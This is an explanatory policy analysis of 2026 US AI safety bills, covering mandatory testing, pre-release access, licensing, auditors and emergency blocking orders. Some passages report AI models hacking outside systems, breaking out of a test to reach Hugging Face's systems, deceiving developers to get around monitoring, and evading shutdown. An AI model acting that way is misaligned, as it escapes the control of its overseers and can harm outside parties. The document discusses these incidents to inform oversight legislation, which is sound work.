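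The arrangement most resembles pre-release access, but it lacks the fixed number of days that normally gives officials time to examine a model. It would still improve on voluntary testing, which companies can abandon at any time. The government could demand the weights of a leading model and run adversarial tests on it using classified knowledge about weapons that no private tester has. The public would learn less than the government. Blumenthal promised that the program would give people the information they need to benefit from AI, but the bill sends the reports to developers and the plans to Congress, and it does not require the department to publish either.

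### Could requests for information work as a veto?

The bill does not give officials a veto over the release of AI models, but they might come close to having one simply by asking developers for more information. Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", according to Reason.

The bill does not limit the number of information requests, and the department issues no certificate that would end them. Officials who dislike a model might therefore be able to delay its release, even though they have no power to refuse it. After the developer supplies the code and weights, they could request the training data, then the records of abandoned training runs, then "detailed information" about some other aspect of the model. As long as a request is outstanding, the developer is arguably out of compliance and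 may not release the model.

The developer has some protection, because the materials must be "necessary to carry out the program" and a request for information ends once the developer has answered it. Much of the material is also easy to transfer. At four bytes a token, 20 trillion tokens of training text take up about 80 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives. A well-organised company could probably meet a long list of requests in weeks.

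The duty to "participate" is a bigger problem, because the bill does not explain what counts as participation. If the department decided that developers participate only by completing its tests, officials could hold up a release by leaving the tests unfinished. This reading has weaknesses, since the program only has to offer testing, and Congress would hardly ask for advice on licensing if it had already given the department a power to refuse. American courts have also become reluctant to find large economic powers in vague clauses. A developer that sued would have a good case, but the lawsuit could easily outlast the model's commercial life. If the developer released the model in the meantime and then lost, it would owe at least $180 million for six months of violation.

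S. 2938 therefore gives officials little power to refuse a model's release but fairly strong power to delay it. An informal delay can be worse for a developer than a formal refusal, because the developer has no decision to appeal.

The government has already used another law in a similar way. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its model Fable 5. LawAI, a legal research institute, says this in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public altogether, and calls the outcome a "de facto licensing regime". Ball's worry is more believable now that officials have used export powers to control a model's release. But they did so without S. 2938, so defeating the bill would not remove the danger.

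Patrick Coyle, who blogs about chemical security, pointed out in *S 2938 Introduced* (2025) that the bill does not limit how the department may share what it receives, whether on its own initiative or under the Freedom of Information Act. General law partly fills this gap, because that act exempts trade secrets and another statute punishes officials who leak them. Theft is probably the greater risk, since the department would hold copies of the most valuable models in the country and the bill sets no security standard for storing them. However, the department runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it has more practice than most agencies at keeping secrets.

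### When a small firm counts as a developer

A covered developer is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a covered system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. The bill does not define "substantially modifies". It also has no exemption for small firms, universities or nonprofits.

In a hypothetical case, a six-person firm with $2 million in yearly revenue downloads an open-weight model with 2 trillion parameters that another company trained on 25 trillion tokens. The original training took 6 × 2 × 10^12 × 2.5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^26 operations. The firm fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of hospital records to draft discharge letters, and sells hospitals in several states access to it. The fine-tuning takes 6 × 2 × 10^12 × 10^8 = 1.2 × 10^21 operations, 1/250,000 of the original training.

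The firm's product is probably a covered system, because the parameters it sells result from all 3 × 10^26 operations. The firm could argue that its version is a new system, trained with only 1.2 × 10^21 operations. A court would be unlikely to accept this, since anyone could then take a covered model out of the law by fine-tuning it for an afternoon.

**Did the firm substantially modify it?** The answer depends on how the change is measured, and a judge could reasonably choose any of three measures. The change is tiny if measured by the computation it took, but large if measured by use, since a general-purpose chatbot has become a medical product. The purpose of the bill suggests a third measure, whether the change affects the risks that the department tests for. Under that measure, a firm that fine-tuned away the model's refusal to discuss pathogens would have modified it substantially,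 while the hospital firm would not.

If the answer is no, the bill almost certainly does not cover the firm. A firm that changed nothing could still be covered if it "owns" the model, but open-weight licenses usually leave ownership with the original developer. The ban on release does not apply either, because only a covered developer can "deploy" under the bill.

If the answer is yes, the firm must participate and hand over materials on request, including the data used to train the system. The firm has its own 100 million tokens, which contain patients' records, but has never had access to the other 25 trillion. The bill makes no exception for materials that a developer does not have. A sensible official would not request the missing data, but such a request would put the firm in breach with no way to comply.

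The fine would put the firm out of business, since one week of fines would total at least $7 million, or three and a half years of revenue. S. 2938 sets $1 million a day as the minimum, so a judge could not reduce it for a small company. S. 5616 would also cover the firm, but it sets $1 million a day as the maximum, so a court could impose a fine of $1,000. S. 2938 has no maximum, so a leading laboratory could not work out in advance what an illegal release would cost and treat the fine as a business expense.

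The original developer may also be abroad and ignore the department. The small American firm would then be the only party officials could easily fine. The firm could avoid this by renting access to a model and writing instructions for it, without changing the weights, but it would then depend on one of the large laboratories.

Congress could fix most of this by defining "substantially modifies". Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, included a definition of "substantial modification" in her 2026 draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. A change counts only if it alters the product's purpose, function or manner of use, and if the original developer neither authorised it nor could reasonably have anticipated it. A change that only reduces a risk does not count. The hospital firm would very likely be safe under this test, because companies that publish weights expect people to fine-tune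 them. But the definition applies only to the part of the draft that deals with lawsuits. The part on federal testing copies S. 2938 almost word for word and leaves "substantially modifies" undefined.

### The plan for permanent oversight

Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight of advanced AI, and then update it every year. If the department took its full 90 days to set up the program, it would have nine months left to test models and write the plan.

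The plan must recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results. Read literally, this requires the secretary to recommend some kind of licensing even if the tests reveal nothing alarming. The plan must also outline continuous, automated monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, and suggest whether the government needs a new office or agency. Separately, the program would develop options, which may include nationalization, for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence. The bill defines this roughly as AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks, works autonomously for long periods and could change itself in ways that escape human control.

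Anderljung and colleagues also wanted standards and tests to come before licensing, whereas the senators' 2023 framework started with the license. If tests come first, Congress is less likely to set a pass mark that nobody can measure. But Congress need not act on the plan, and a secretary serving a president opposed to regulation could write one with very little substance.

Supporters and critics largely agree that the program would lead toward more regulation. Coyle thought it "certain to morph into an active regulatory effort". MIRI listed as one of the bill's benefits that it would set a precedent for imposing costs, "even small ones", on AI development when necessary. Anyone who thinks licensing would be a mistake therefore has a reason to oppose the bill, even though its immediate demands are light.

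### The bill in Congress

Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025), the first report on S. 2938, contrasted the bill with the White House's warnings that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China. Reason similarly objected that developers would spend time and money on safety instead of on keeping the American lead. Hawley replied in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026): "It's pretty modest, our bill is, honestly." That is fair for a large laboratory, which already tests its models and could hand over the files at little expense, but much less fair for a firm with six employees.

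Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, backed the bill from the start. Its president, Brad Carson, called it "a welcome show of bipartisan support" in FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. Blackburn became the second cosponsor on March 19, 2026, according to PRIA's bill tracker entry, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. She chairs a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee, which has the bill. Her support might be enough to get it considered there unless industry opposition stopped it, according to *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026).

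Blackburn's own draft would place the testing program in a larger package, with rules on children's safety, copyright and job losses, and a repeal of Section 230. It would also let people sue developers for defective AI products. Under the draft, a product that breaks an applicable safety law is defective with respect to the risks that law addresses, but a developer that obeys the law can still lose in court. A company could take part in every federal test and still face the same lawsuits. Schwartzstein and Shleifer's argument that advance standards can encourage entry depends on protecting companies that comply from liability, which the draft does not do.

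In September 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote. They wrote in their letter, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). The incidents are a good argument for testing by outsiders but a weaker one for this bill, because a ban on release cannot stop a model that breaks out while its developer is still testing it. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation group Apollo Research, told a Senate subcommittee on September 30 that evaluations should be mandatory during development and internal use (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

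At that hearing Blumenthal urged his colleagues to support S. 2938. Hawley, who chaired it, focused on a new bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design. Most of the other Republicans present spoke about keeping up with China. House Speaker Mike Johnson had already said that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. S. 2938 would need 60 votes in the Senate. It also faced competition from another safety bill, which senators from both parties were preparing, as Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged at the end of September that the only AI measure Congress might plausibly pass before the midterm elections was one about electricity costs.

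The bill trackers list no votes on S. 2938, and the latest action in LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* is the bill's referral to the Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it. The bill will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it becomes law first.

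## The Warner and Sanders bills of 2026: federal access before release and a new AI department

S. 2938 would let officials demand a model but sets no fixed period for examining it. In 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed such a period twice, first 21 days and then 45. Neither of his bills clearly lets officials refuse a release. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would require approval from a new federal department before the public could use any advanced model.

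### Three weeks of access for the National Security Agency

Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061) on July 21, 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, according to Policy Soup's *S. 5061 (119th) Legislative Design*. The bill had no cosponsors.

The provider of a frontier model would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to it at least 21 calendar days before putting it on the market. The NSA collects foreign electronic intelligence and helps protect government networks. It would receive the model's weights and the software needed to run them, so its staff could test the model on their own computers and fine-tune it to see what it does without its safeguards. Providers would not have to hand over training data, whereas S. 2938 would let officials demand it.

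S. 5061 makes only the access mandatory, although Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) described this as mandatory government testing. The bill sets no pass mark, and the NSA could not extend the 21 days or forbid the release. If its testers found on day 20 that a model could shut down a power grid, the provider could still release it on schedule. The NSA would send "voluntary security guidance", which the provider could ignore. The bill is therefore a clear case of pre-release access, much like the FDA's rule for new supplement ingredients.

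During the three weeks, the NSA would also have to run a secure test-bed where operators of critical infrastructure and their software suppliers could try the unreleased model against their own systems. This may be the most useful idea in the bill. A model that is good at finding software flaws does most of its damage before the flaws are fixed, so a head start helps defenders even if nobody can stop the release. But three weeks is short for a utility with old industrial equipment, and the bill authorises no new money for the test-bed. The NSA would have to draw on resources provided under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

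Before release, providers would also have to enter each frontier model in a public registry run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They could contest whether a particular model must be registered.

### A definition based on what a model can do

S. 5061 covers any model, or system of several models, that shows "high levels of performance" at tasks that seriously endanger national security, economic security, or public health or safety. It also covers models and systems that "could be modified" to do so. Unlike S. 5616 and S. 2938, it has no compute threshold.

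This definition would cover small models that a compute threshold misses. Training a specialised biology model with 3 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes 6 × 3 × 10^9 × 10^12 = 1.8 × 10^22 operations, less than a five-thousandth of the 10^26 threshold in the other two bills. S. 5061 would cover this model if it were very good at designing dangerous viruses, but S. 2938 would not. The definition also needs no updating as training runs grow or algorithms improve.

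The bill's wording may leave a developer unsure whether the law applies. The phrase "could be modified" sets no limit on effort, and almost any large model could learn something dangerous with enough further training. A court would presumably infer some limit, but a developer would have to guess what it would be. "High levels of performance" is also vague, because the bill does not specify whether the comparison is with a novice, an expert or other models.

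Warner's bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST to develop technical evaluations for deciding which abilities meet the bill's definition. The Secretary of Commerce would have to set up the board within 90 days of enactment, and it would have to meet within 120. The bill sets no deadline for the evaluations, but the duty to give access has no delayed start, so developers would have to apply the definition themselves for at least the first months. The bill also does not make the board's evaluations binding.

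The board would include officials chosen by five agencies and outside experts, some of them from AI companies. Members could not take part in votes that would directly and materially benefit their employers. The rule is sensible, but almost any decision about which models are covered would benefit some company. A strict reading could therefore exclude the industry's experts from those decisions, which are the board's main task.

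The bill also does not define "provider" or exempt small firms. The six-person firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model for hospitals could well be a provider. Compliance would be easier for it than under S. 2938, since it has the weights and would not be asked for the original developer's training data. Its main burden would be the waiting period, which might apply again to every update because the bill does not specify when a changed model counts as new.

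### When the fine applies

The minimum fine is $100,000 a day, a tenth of the figure in S. 2938. It applies only to providers that fail to give the NSA access on time. The summary in PRIA's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* also applies it to failures to register, but the bill's penalty clause does not.

The way of counting days is odd. A provider that breaks the access rule owes the fine for each day its model is on the market without the NSA's guidance. The days therefore depend partly on how fast the NSA works, and the bill gives it no deadline. Taken literally, the clause leads to these results:

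| What the provider does | Fine |
|---|---|
| Gives access 21 days early, but the NSA sends no guidance | None, because the provider broke no rule |
| Gives access 5 days early and has the guidance by release | None, because there are no days to count |
| Gives access on release day and gets the guidance 30 days later | At least $3 million |
| Never gives access | At least $100,000 for every day on the market |

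Before going to court, the attorney general would have to warn the provider and allow it seven days to fix the violation by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access. The bill does not expressly cancel fines for the earlier days, but that seems to be the purpose. If so, a company could release a model early, keep it on sale while officials prepared their warning, and pay nothing if it withdrew the model in time. It would presumably have to wait another 21 days before releasing the model again, and for a popular product that interruption may hurt more than the fine. A model that earns $1 billion a year brings in about $2.7 million a day, far more than the daily fine of $100,000, although a court could set a higher amount.

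Open-weight models fit this system badly. A developer that has published its weights cannot withdraw them, so it cannot use the seven days. But the fine applies to a model "controlled by that person", and the developer could argue that it no longer controls copies on other people's computers. If a court agreed, the bill would have no fine for open-weight releases, even though they cannot be reversed. Congress could fix this by basing the fine on the act of release.

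### The AI Safety Board bill

In September Warner offered a stronger bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Under the bill, as described in Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release.

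| Question | S. 5061 (July) | AI Safety Board bill (September) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets access? | The NSA | A new board in the Department of Commerce |
| How long before release? | 21 days | 45 days |
| What can the authorities ask of developers? | Access and registration; the security guidance is voluntary | Access, safety plans and compliance with standards |
| Must developers report incidents? | No, reporting is voluntary | Yes, within 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security |

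Roll Call did not report that the board could refuse a release, so the bill is best classed as pre-release access combined with binding standards. Whether this would amount to a veto depends on what the standards demand. If the board required every frontier model to resist 99% of a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), a developer would break the law by releasing one that resisted only 95%. After 45 days with the model, the board would know this before the release and could ask a judge to stop it, if the law let the board go to court.

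This still differs from a license, because a developer could read the standard before training and test its own model against it. The board would also have to show a breach, whereas under licensing the applicant has to persuade the agency. The difference shrinks if the standards are vague. A rule that models must be "adequately secure", for example, would give the board about as much discretion as a licensing agency has.

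On September 29, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill, which did not yet have a number, by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if one senator objects. He called the request "really simple" and the bill "as pared down as possible", and said every senator he had talked to, in both parties, thought Congress needed to act. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat and cosponsor, asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves when they could maximise their share price instead.

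Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standards to deal with the growing patchwork of state AI laws and warned against legislating hastily. Cruz was working on his own bill with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, but Everett and Gold (2026) had reported that morning in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it might not appear before the election.

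Cruz had a fair point about haste, because unanimous consent would have skipped the committee stage, where senators could have defined "enforceable" and decided where a developer could appeal. His point about authority is harder to judge, because it depends on how far courts could review the board's decisions. A board that writes standards, examines models and punishes violations has a lot of power over an industry, as many federal agencies do.

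Warner answered on October 1 that he would keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). He did not expect Congress to return until after the November 3 midterm elections. Schatz wanted the Senate to return early if AI caused a catastrophe before then, and otherwise to take up the issue in the session after the election.

### The voluntary order and the White House accord

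Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, had already set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, according to CQ Roll Call reporter Mollenkamp. For a company that already cooperates, S. 5061 would change less than its fines suggest. The company could no longer choose the dates or stop taking part, but it could still ignore the NSA's advice.

Ten days later the administration showed that it could compel developers anyway. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026) describes the Commerce Department export-control directive that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. The directive also covered a second model, Mythos 5, and applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The department cited an undisclosed national security concern, which officials later described as a narrow jailbreak finding. Anthropic could not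 reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours. The two sides then negotiated in private for 18 days.

In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its standards. They complained of "haphazard responses" to models from Anthropic and OpenAI and of unresolved basic questions about how the June order would work (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

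This episode weakens the argument that voluntary review leaves companies free. A developer could decline the review and then lose its customers overnight, under an export-control power with no published test or timetable. Three weeks of access might have let officials find the jailbreak before anyone depended on the models. But S. 5061 would leave the export-control power in place, so a developer could wait the full 21 days, hear nothing from the NSA and still receive the same order a week after release.

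On the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Trump hosted the heads of AI and technology companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. He and the executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to Roll Call, it sets out the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and then lists specific steps. The signatories added that it might make sense over time to turn these steps into law.

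House Speaker Mike Johnson praised the accord for its "robust internal controls and layers of internal and external review", and promised further deliberation but no legislation. When a reporter asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people." The accord could still matter if the companies keep to it, and Congress could copy its written commitments. But voluntary promises are least reliable when disclosure would hurt a company's share price, and Warner's September bill would require companies to report serious incidents even in those cases.

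### The Sanders bill

Sanders and Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence has written rules for it.

Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports two definitions of superintelligence in the bill. One covers a system that outdoes human thinking in "most domains or tasks", and the other covers a system that could both plan and bring about humanity's destruction or loss of power. The sponsors' early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* by Sanders and Casar, was broader. It included systems that merely match people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could "easily" modify to do so. The change matters a great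 deal because some people would say that the leading models of 2026 already meet the earlier description. "Most domains or tasks" is still hard to apply, because the answer depends on how one lists the tasks.

Other advanced models would need permission. Stan gives the threshold as 10^25 operations, which is a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938 and about the same as the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 9 trillion tokens would cross it, at 6 × 2 × 10^11 × 9 × 10^12 = 1.08 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI's counts suggest that the bill would affect far more than a few very large projects.

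Stan and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe different parts of the procedure. Together they give this sequence for a developer:

1. Development of advanced models stops as soon as the bill becomes law.
2. The pause ends when the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules.
3. The developer obtains a charter from the department. Any company that builds or sells advanced AI needs one.
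4. It submits a plan to the department before developing a model.
5. It gets the department's final approval before releasing the model to the public.

The charter is a license and the last step is premarket approval, so Sanders and Casar would require both, as drug regulators do when they license a factory and also approve each medicine. If the department did not answer an application, the model could not go on sale. S. 5616 and S. 2938 require neither a license nor premarket approval.

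The department would write rules setting out much of what a developer would have to show, with advice from a board of scientific and technical experts. But Casar pointed to one fixed limit, a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. A developer would presumably have to show that its model had none of them.

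That could be very difficult. A model that can play poker or write dialogue for a con artist has some capacity to deceive, and a coding model that can edit the program it runs in can arguably modify its own functions. If the department took these words literally, it might approve no capable model. It could more sensibly judge how strong each ability was and whether the developer's safeguards controlled it, but officials would then have wide discretion over who could sell AI. The sponsors' summary points toward this second approach for some dangers, because it would have the agency supervise the removal of abilities such as evading shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks.

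A president could also prolong the pause, even unintentionally, by leaving the department's posts empty. Opponents of AI regulation would therefore have a strong reason to staff the new regulator quickly, while supporters of a long pause would gain from delay. A fixed end date would remove these incentives, but development could then resume before any rules existed.

Small firms would find the charter hard to avoid. The hospital firm sells a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, 30 times the threshold. On Stan's description, the firm would need a charter because it sells advanced AI, whether or not it had "substantially modified" the model. Under S. 2938, that modification would matter. A company that only resold someone else's model might also need a charter.

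People who violated or tried to get around the pause and the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years, a term the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution, which even the richest could not treat as a business expense.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

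Others objected to a pause at home without an agreement abroad. The bill would direct the government to seek international bans and to use export controls in the meantime, but the domestic pause would not depend on either. If foreign developers kept working, American developers would lose time until the department opened.

Casar defended mandatory rules by arguing that letting companies set their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry". Drug companies cannot set their own, but most software companies can. The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress that, as Cappelletti noted, had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

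## Audits and blocking orders: the alternatives before Congress in 2026

The Sanders bill would keep an advanced model off the market until officials approved it. Most of the other AI safety legislation that members of Congress worked on in 2026 would let developers release models without waiting for approval, but would require outside audits of the developers and allow the government to intervene if a model looked dangerous enough.

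### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Its more than 250 pages covered subjects ranging from school teachers to liquid cooling. In July they rewrote the part on frontier models and introduced it as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) (H.R. 9925). LegiScan's bill tracker entry, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists three sponsors from each party.

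The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer's duties depend on its revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous three years, including those of its affiliates.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
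| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | The same, plus a public risk framework, a yearly audit, registration and regular reports on internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | The same, plus continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization |

The June draft used revenue alone and exempted anyone with $50 million a year or less. The July bill has no such floor, so a start-up without customers would have to report on its models. But the upper tiers require both high revenue and high spending. A laboratory that spent $5 billion of its investors' money on research but had no revenue would stay in the lowest tier and need neither a framework nor an auditor, even though it could be working on the most dangerous systems.

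The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation, but only Congress could lower them.

The bill would probably not cover the six-person firm that fine-tunes a model for hospitals. It applies to a company that has trained a frontier model "using" the threshold amount of computing power, and the firm's own fine-tuning used about 1/83,000 of that amount. Officials could argue that the original training run also counts. Even then, the firm would only have to publish a report on its model and report incidents, which is far less than S. 2938 could require.

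### Model reports, incidents and risk frameworks

The report on each new model resembles a model card, the industry's term for a public description of a model's purpose and test results. It would have to cover the intended uses, any restrictions, the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and whether outsiders took part in those assessments. The developer may publish it at the same time as the model, so officials would get no time to examine anything before release, whereas Warner's bills would give them 21 or 45 days.

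Developers would have to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the June draft allowed 15 days, and that three of the four kinds of incident need not involve any harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

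In its risk framework, a large developer would explain how it identifies dangerous abilities, decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and protects the weights from theft. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements, and the developer would have to follow its own framework. If a developer promised in its framework never to release a model above a certain level of risk and then released one, the attorney general could seek a court order and penalties of up to $1 million a day.

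A developer could also rewrite that test by changing its framework. It has 30 days after a significant change to publish a justification, so it could relax a commitment, release the model the next day and explain the change a month later, as long as the new version still met the official minimum.

### Licensed auditors

Under the FRONTIER Act, auditors would check once a year whether large developers had followed their own frameworks. Very large developers would also need an independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether their frameworks and practices were good enough. IVOs would need a license from the Commerce Department, but developers would not.

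IVOs would apply a cost-benefit test, accepting a developer's safeguards if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A model expected to bring $20 billion in benefits would pass despite a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster, because the expected loss is $1 billion. The test allows more danger in more useful models, which is defensible. But nobody has a reliable way to estimate the expected benefits or losses, and two competent assessors could easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

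An IVO would report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to describe what it will do about any problems, and the IVO would have seven days to give its opinion of that response. Within 30 days of the report, the developer would have to send the government a summary of the findings with the IVO's opinion, and publish a redacted version of the report.

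The bill would fine a developer for refusing access or missing these deadlines, but no clause clearly requires the developer to fix the problems the IVO finds. A company could answer that it would change nothing, receive a damning opinion, forward it on time and keep selling the model. Bad publicity might prevent this. If it didn't, the government would need an emergency order, which would require finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

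The assessments might also start late. Developers do not have to hire an IVO until a year after the Commerce Department first licenses one that has room for clients, so if no organization qualifies, the duty never begins. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) sees no existing private market for independent assurance, so it argues that the government should conduct the assessments itself at first.

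Another weak point is that the developer picks its IVO and presumably pays it, which gives the IVO a reason not to report every defect. The bill creates an opposing incentive, since an IVO can lose its license if models it verified turn out badly, unless it had flagged the problem and recommended an adequate fix. The bill also shields IVOs from nearly all lawsuits.

Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, 2026, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revision includes corrective orders and assigned evaluators, which bear on both weaknesses. A corrective order would let officials require a repair without first determining that an emergency exists. If such an order could also suspend a release until the repair was done, the scheme would come fairly close to requiring approval for any model with a known defect.

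Good evidence supports assigning auditors to companies. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) randomly assigned pollution auditors to factories, paid them from a central fund and checked their work. These auditors were 80% less likely than ordinary ones to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Measuring smoke is much easier than determining whether an AI model might deceive its developer, but auditors in both fields have the same conflict of interest when the company they audit chooses and pays them.

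### Emergency orders

The July bill would create a quick procedure for blocking orders, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must give the developer a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer then has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but may appoint the hearing officer who judges that evidence. The order lapses by day 45 unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times by making a new finding.

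A developer could go to court only to challenge a final order or to claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. The federal district court in Washington would hear the case quickly, but could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The order would stay in force during the case unless the judge suspended it. Violating the order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could carry up to 10 years in prison.

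If the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse on day 45, no court will ordinarily review it. By then, the developer of a model that earns $1 billion a year would have lost about $123 million. A single provisional order might ruin a launch, although the Secretary could not issue a second one on the same facts.

The word "imminent" also limits the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a present or impending catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing, in certain ways, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Read literally, these definitions require the risk to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A judge might insist on the ordinary meaning of "imminent", but under such a deferential standard of review, a Secretary who relied on the literal reading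 would have a good chance of prevailing.

Orders would also apply to fine-tuned versions of a model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. But they would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Someone who downloaded the weights a week before the order and works alone would probably be free to keep using them. The emergency power would therefore work well against a model on a company's own servers but badly against open weights.

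Section 8 would be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would give developers some protection from orders like the export-control directive that took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, but only when officials cited such a risk. Officials who cited a lesser danger, such as a narrow jailbreak, could argue that the limit did not apply to them. They would then have more freedom to act against small risks than against large ones, which the sponsors almost certainly did not intend.

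Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a similar power for the Department of Homeland Security in their AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would also require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). This requirement is a useful complement to the department's power, since a shutdown order achieves little if the company can't carry it out.

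### State laws and the SAFE AI Act

The FRONTIER Act has lost more support over state law than over any other issue. The June draft would have overridden state rules "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Roll Call reported that these included a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Bullock (2026) concluded in *Congress Should Do Something* that the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that overriding so much state law made it harmful on balance.

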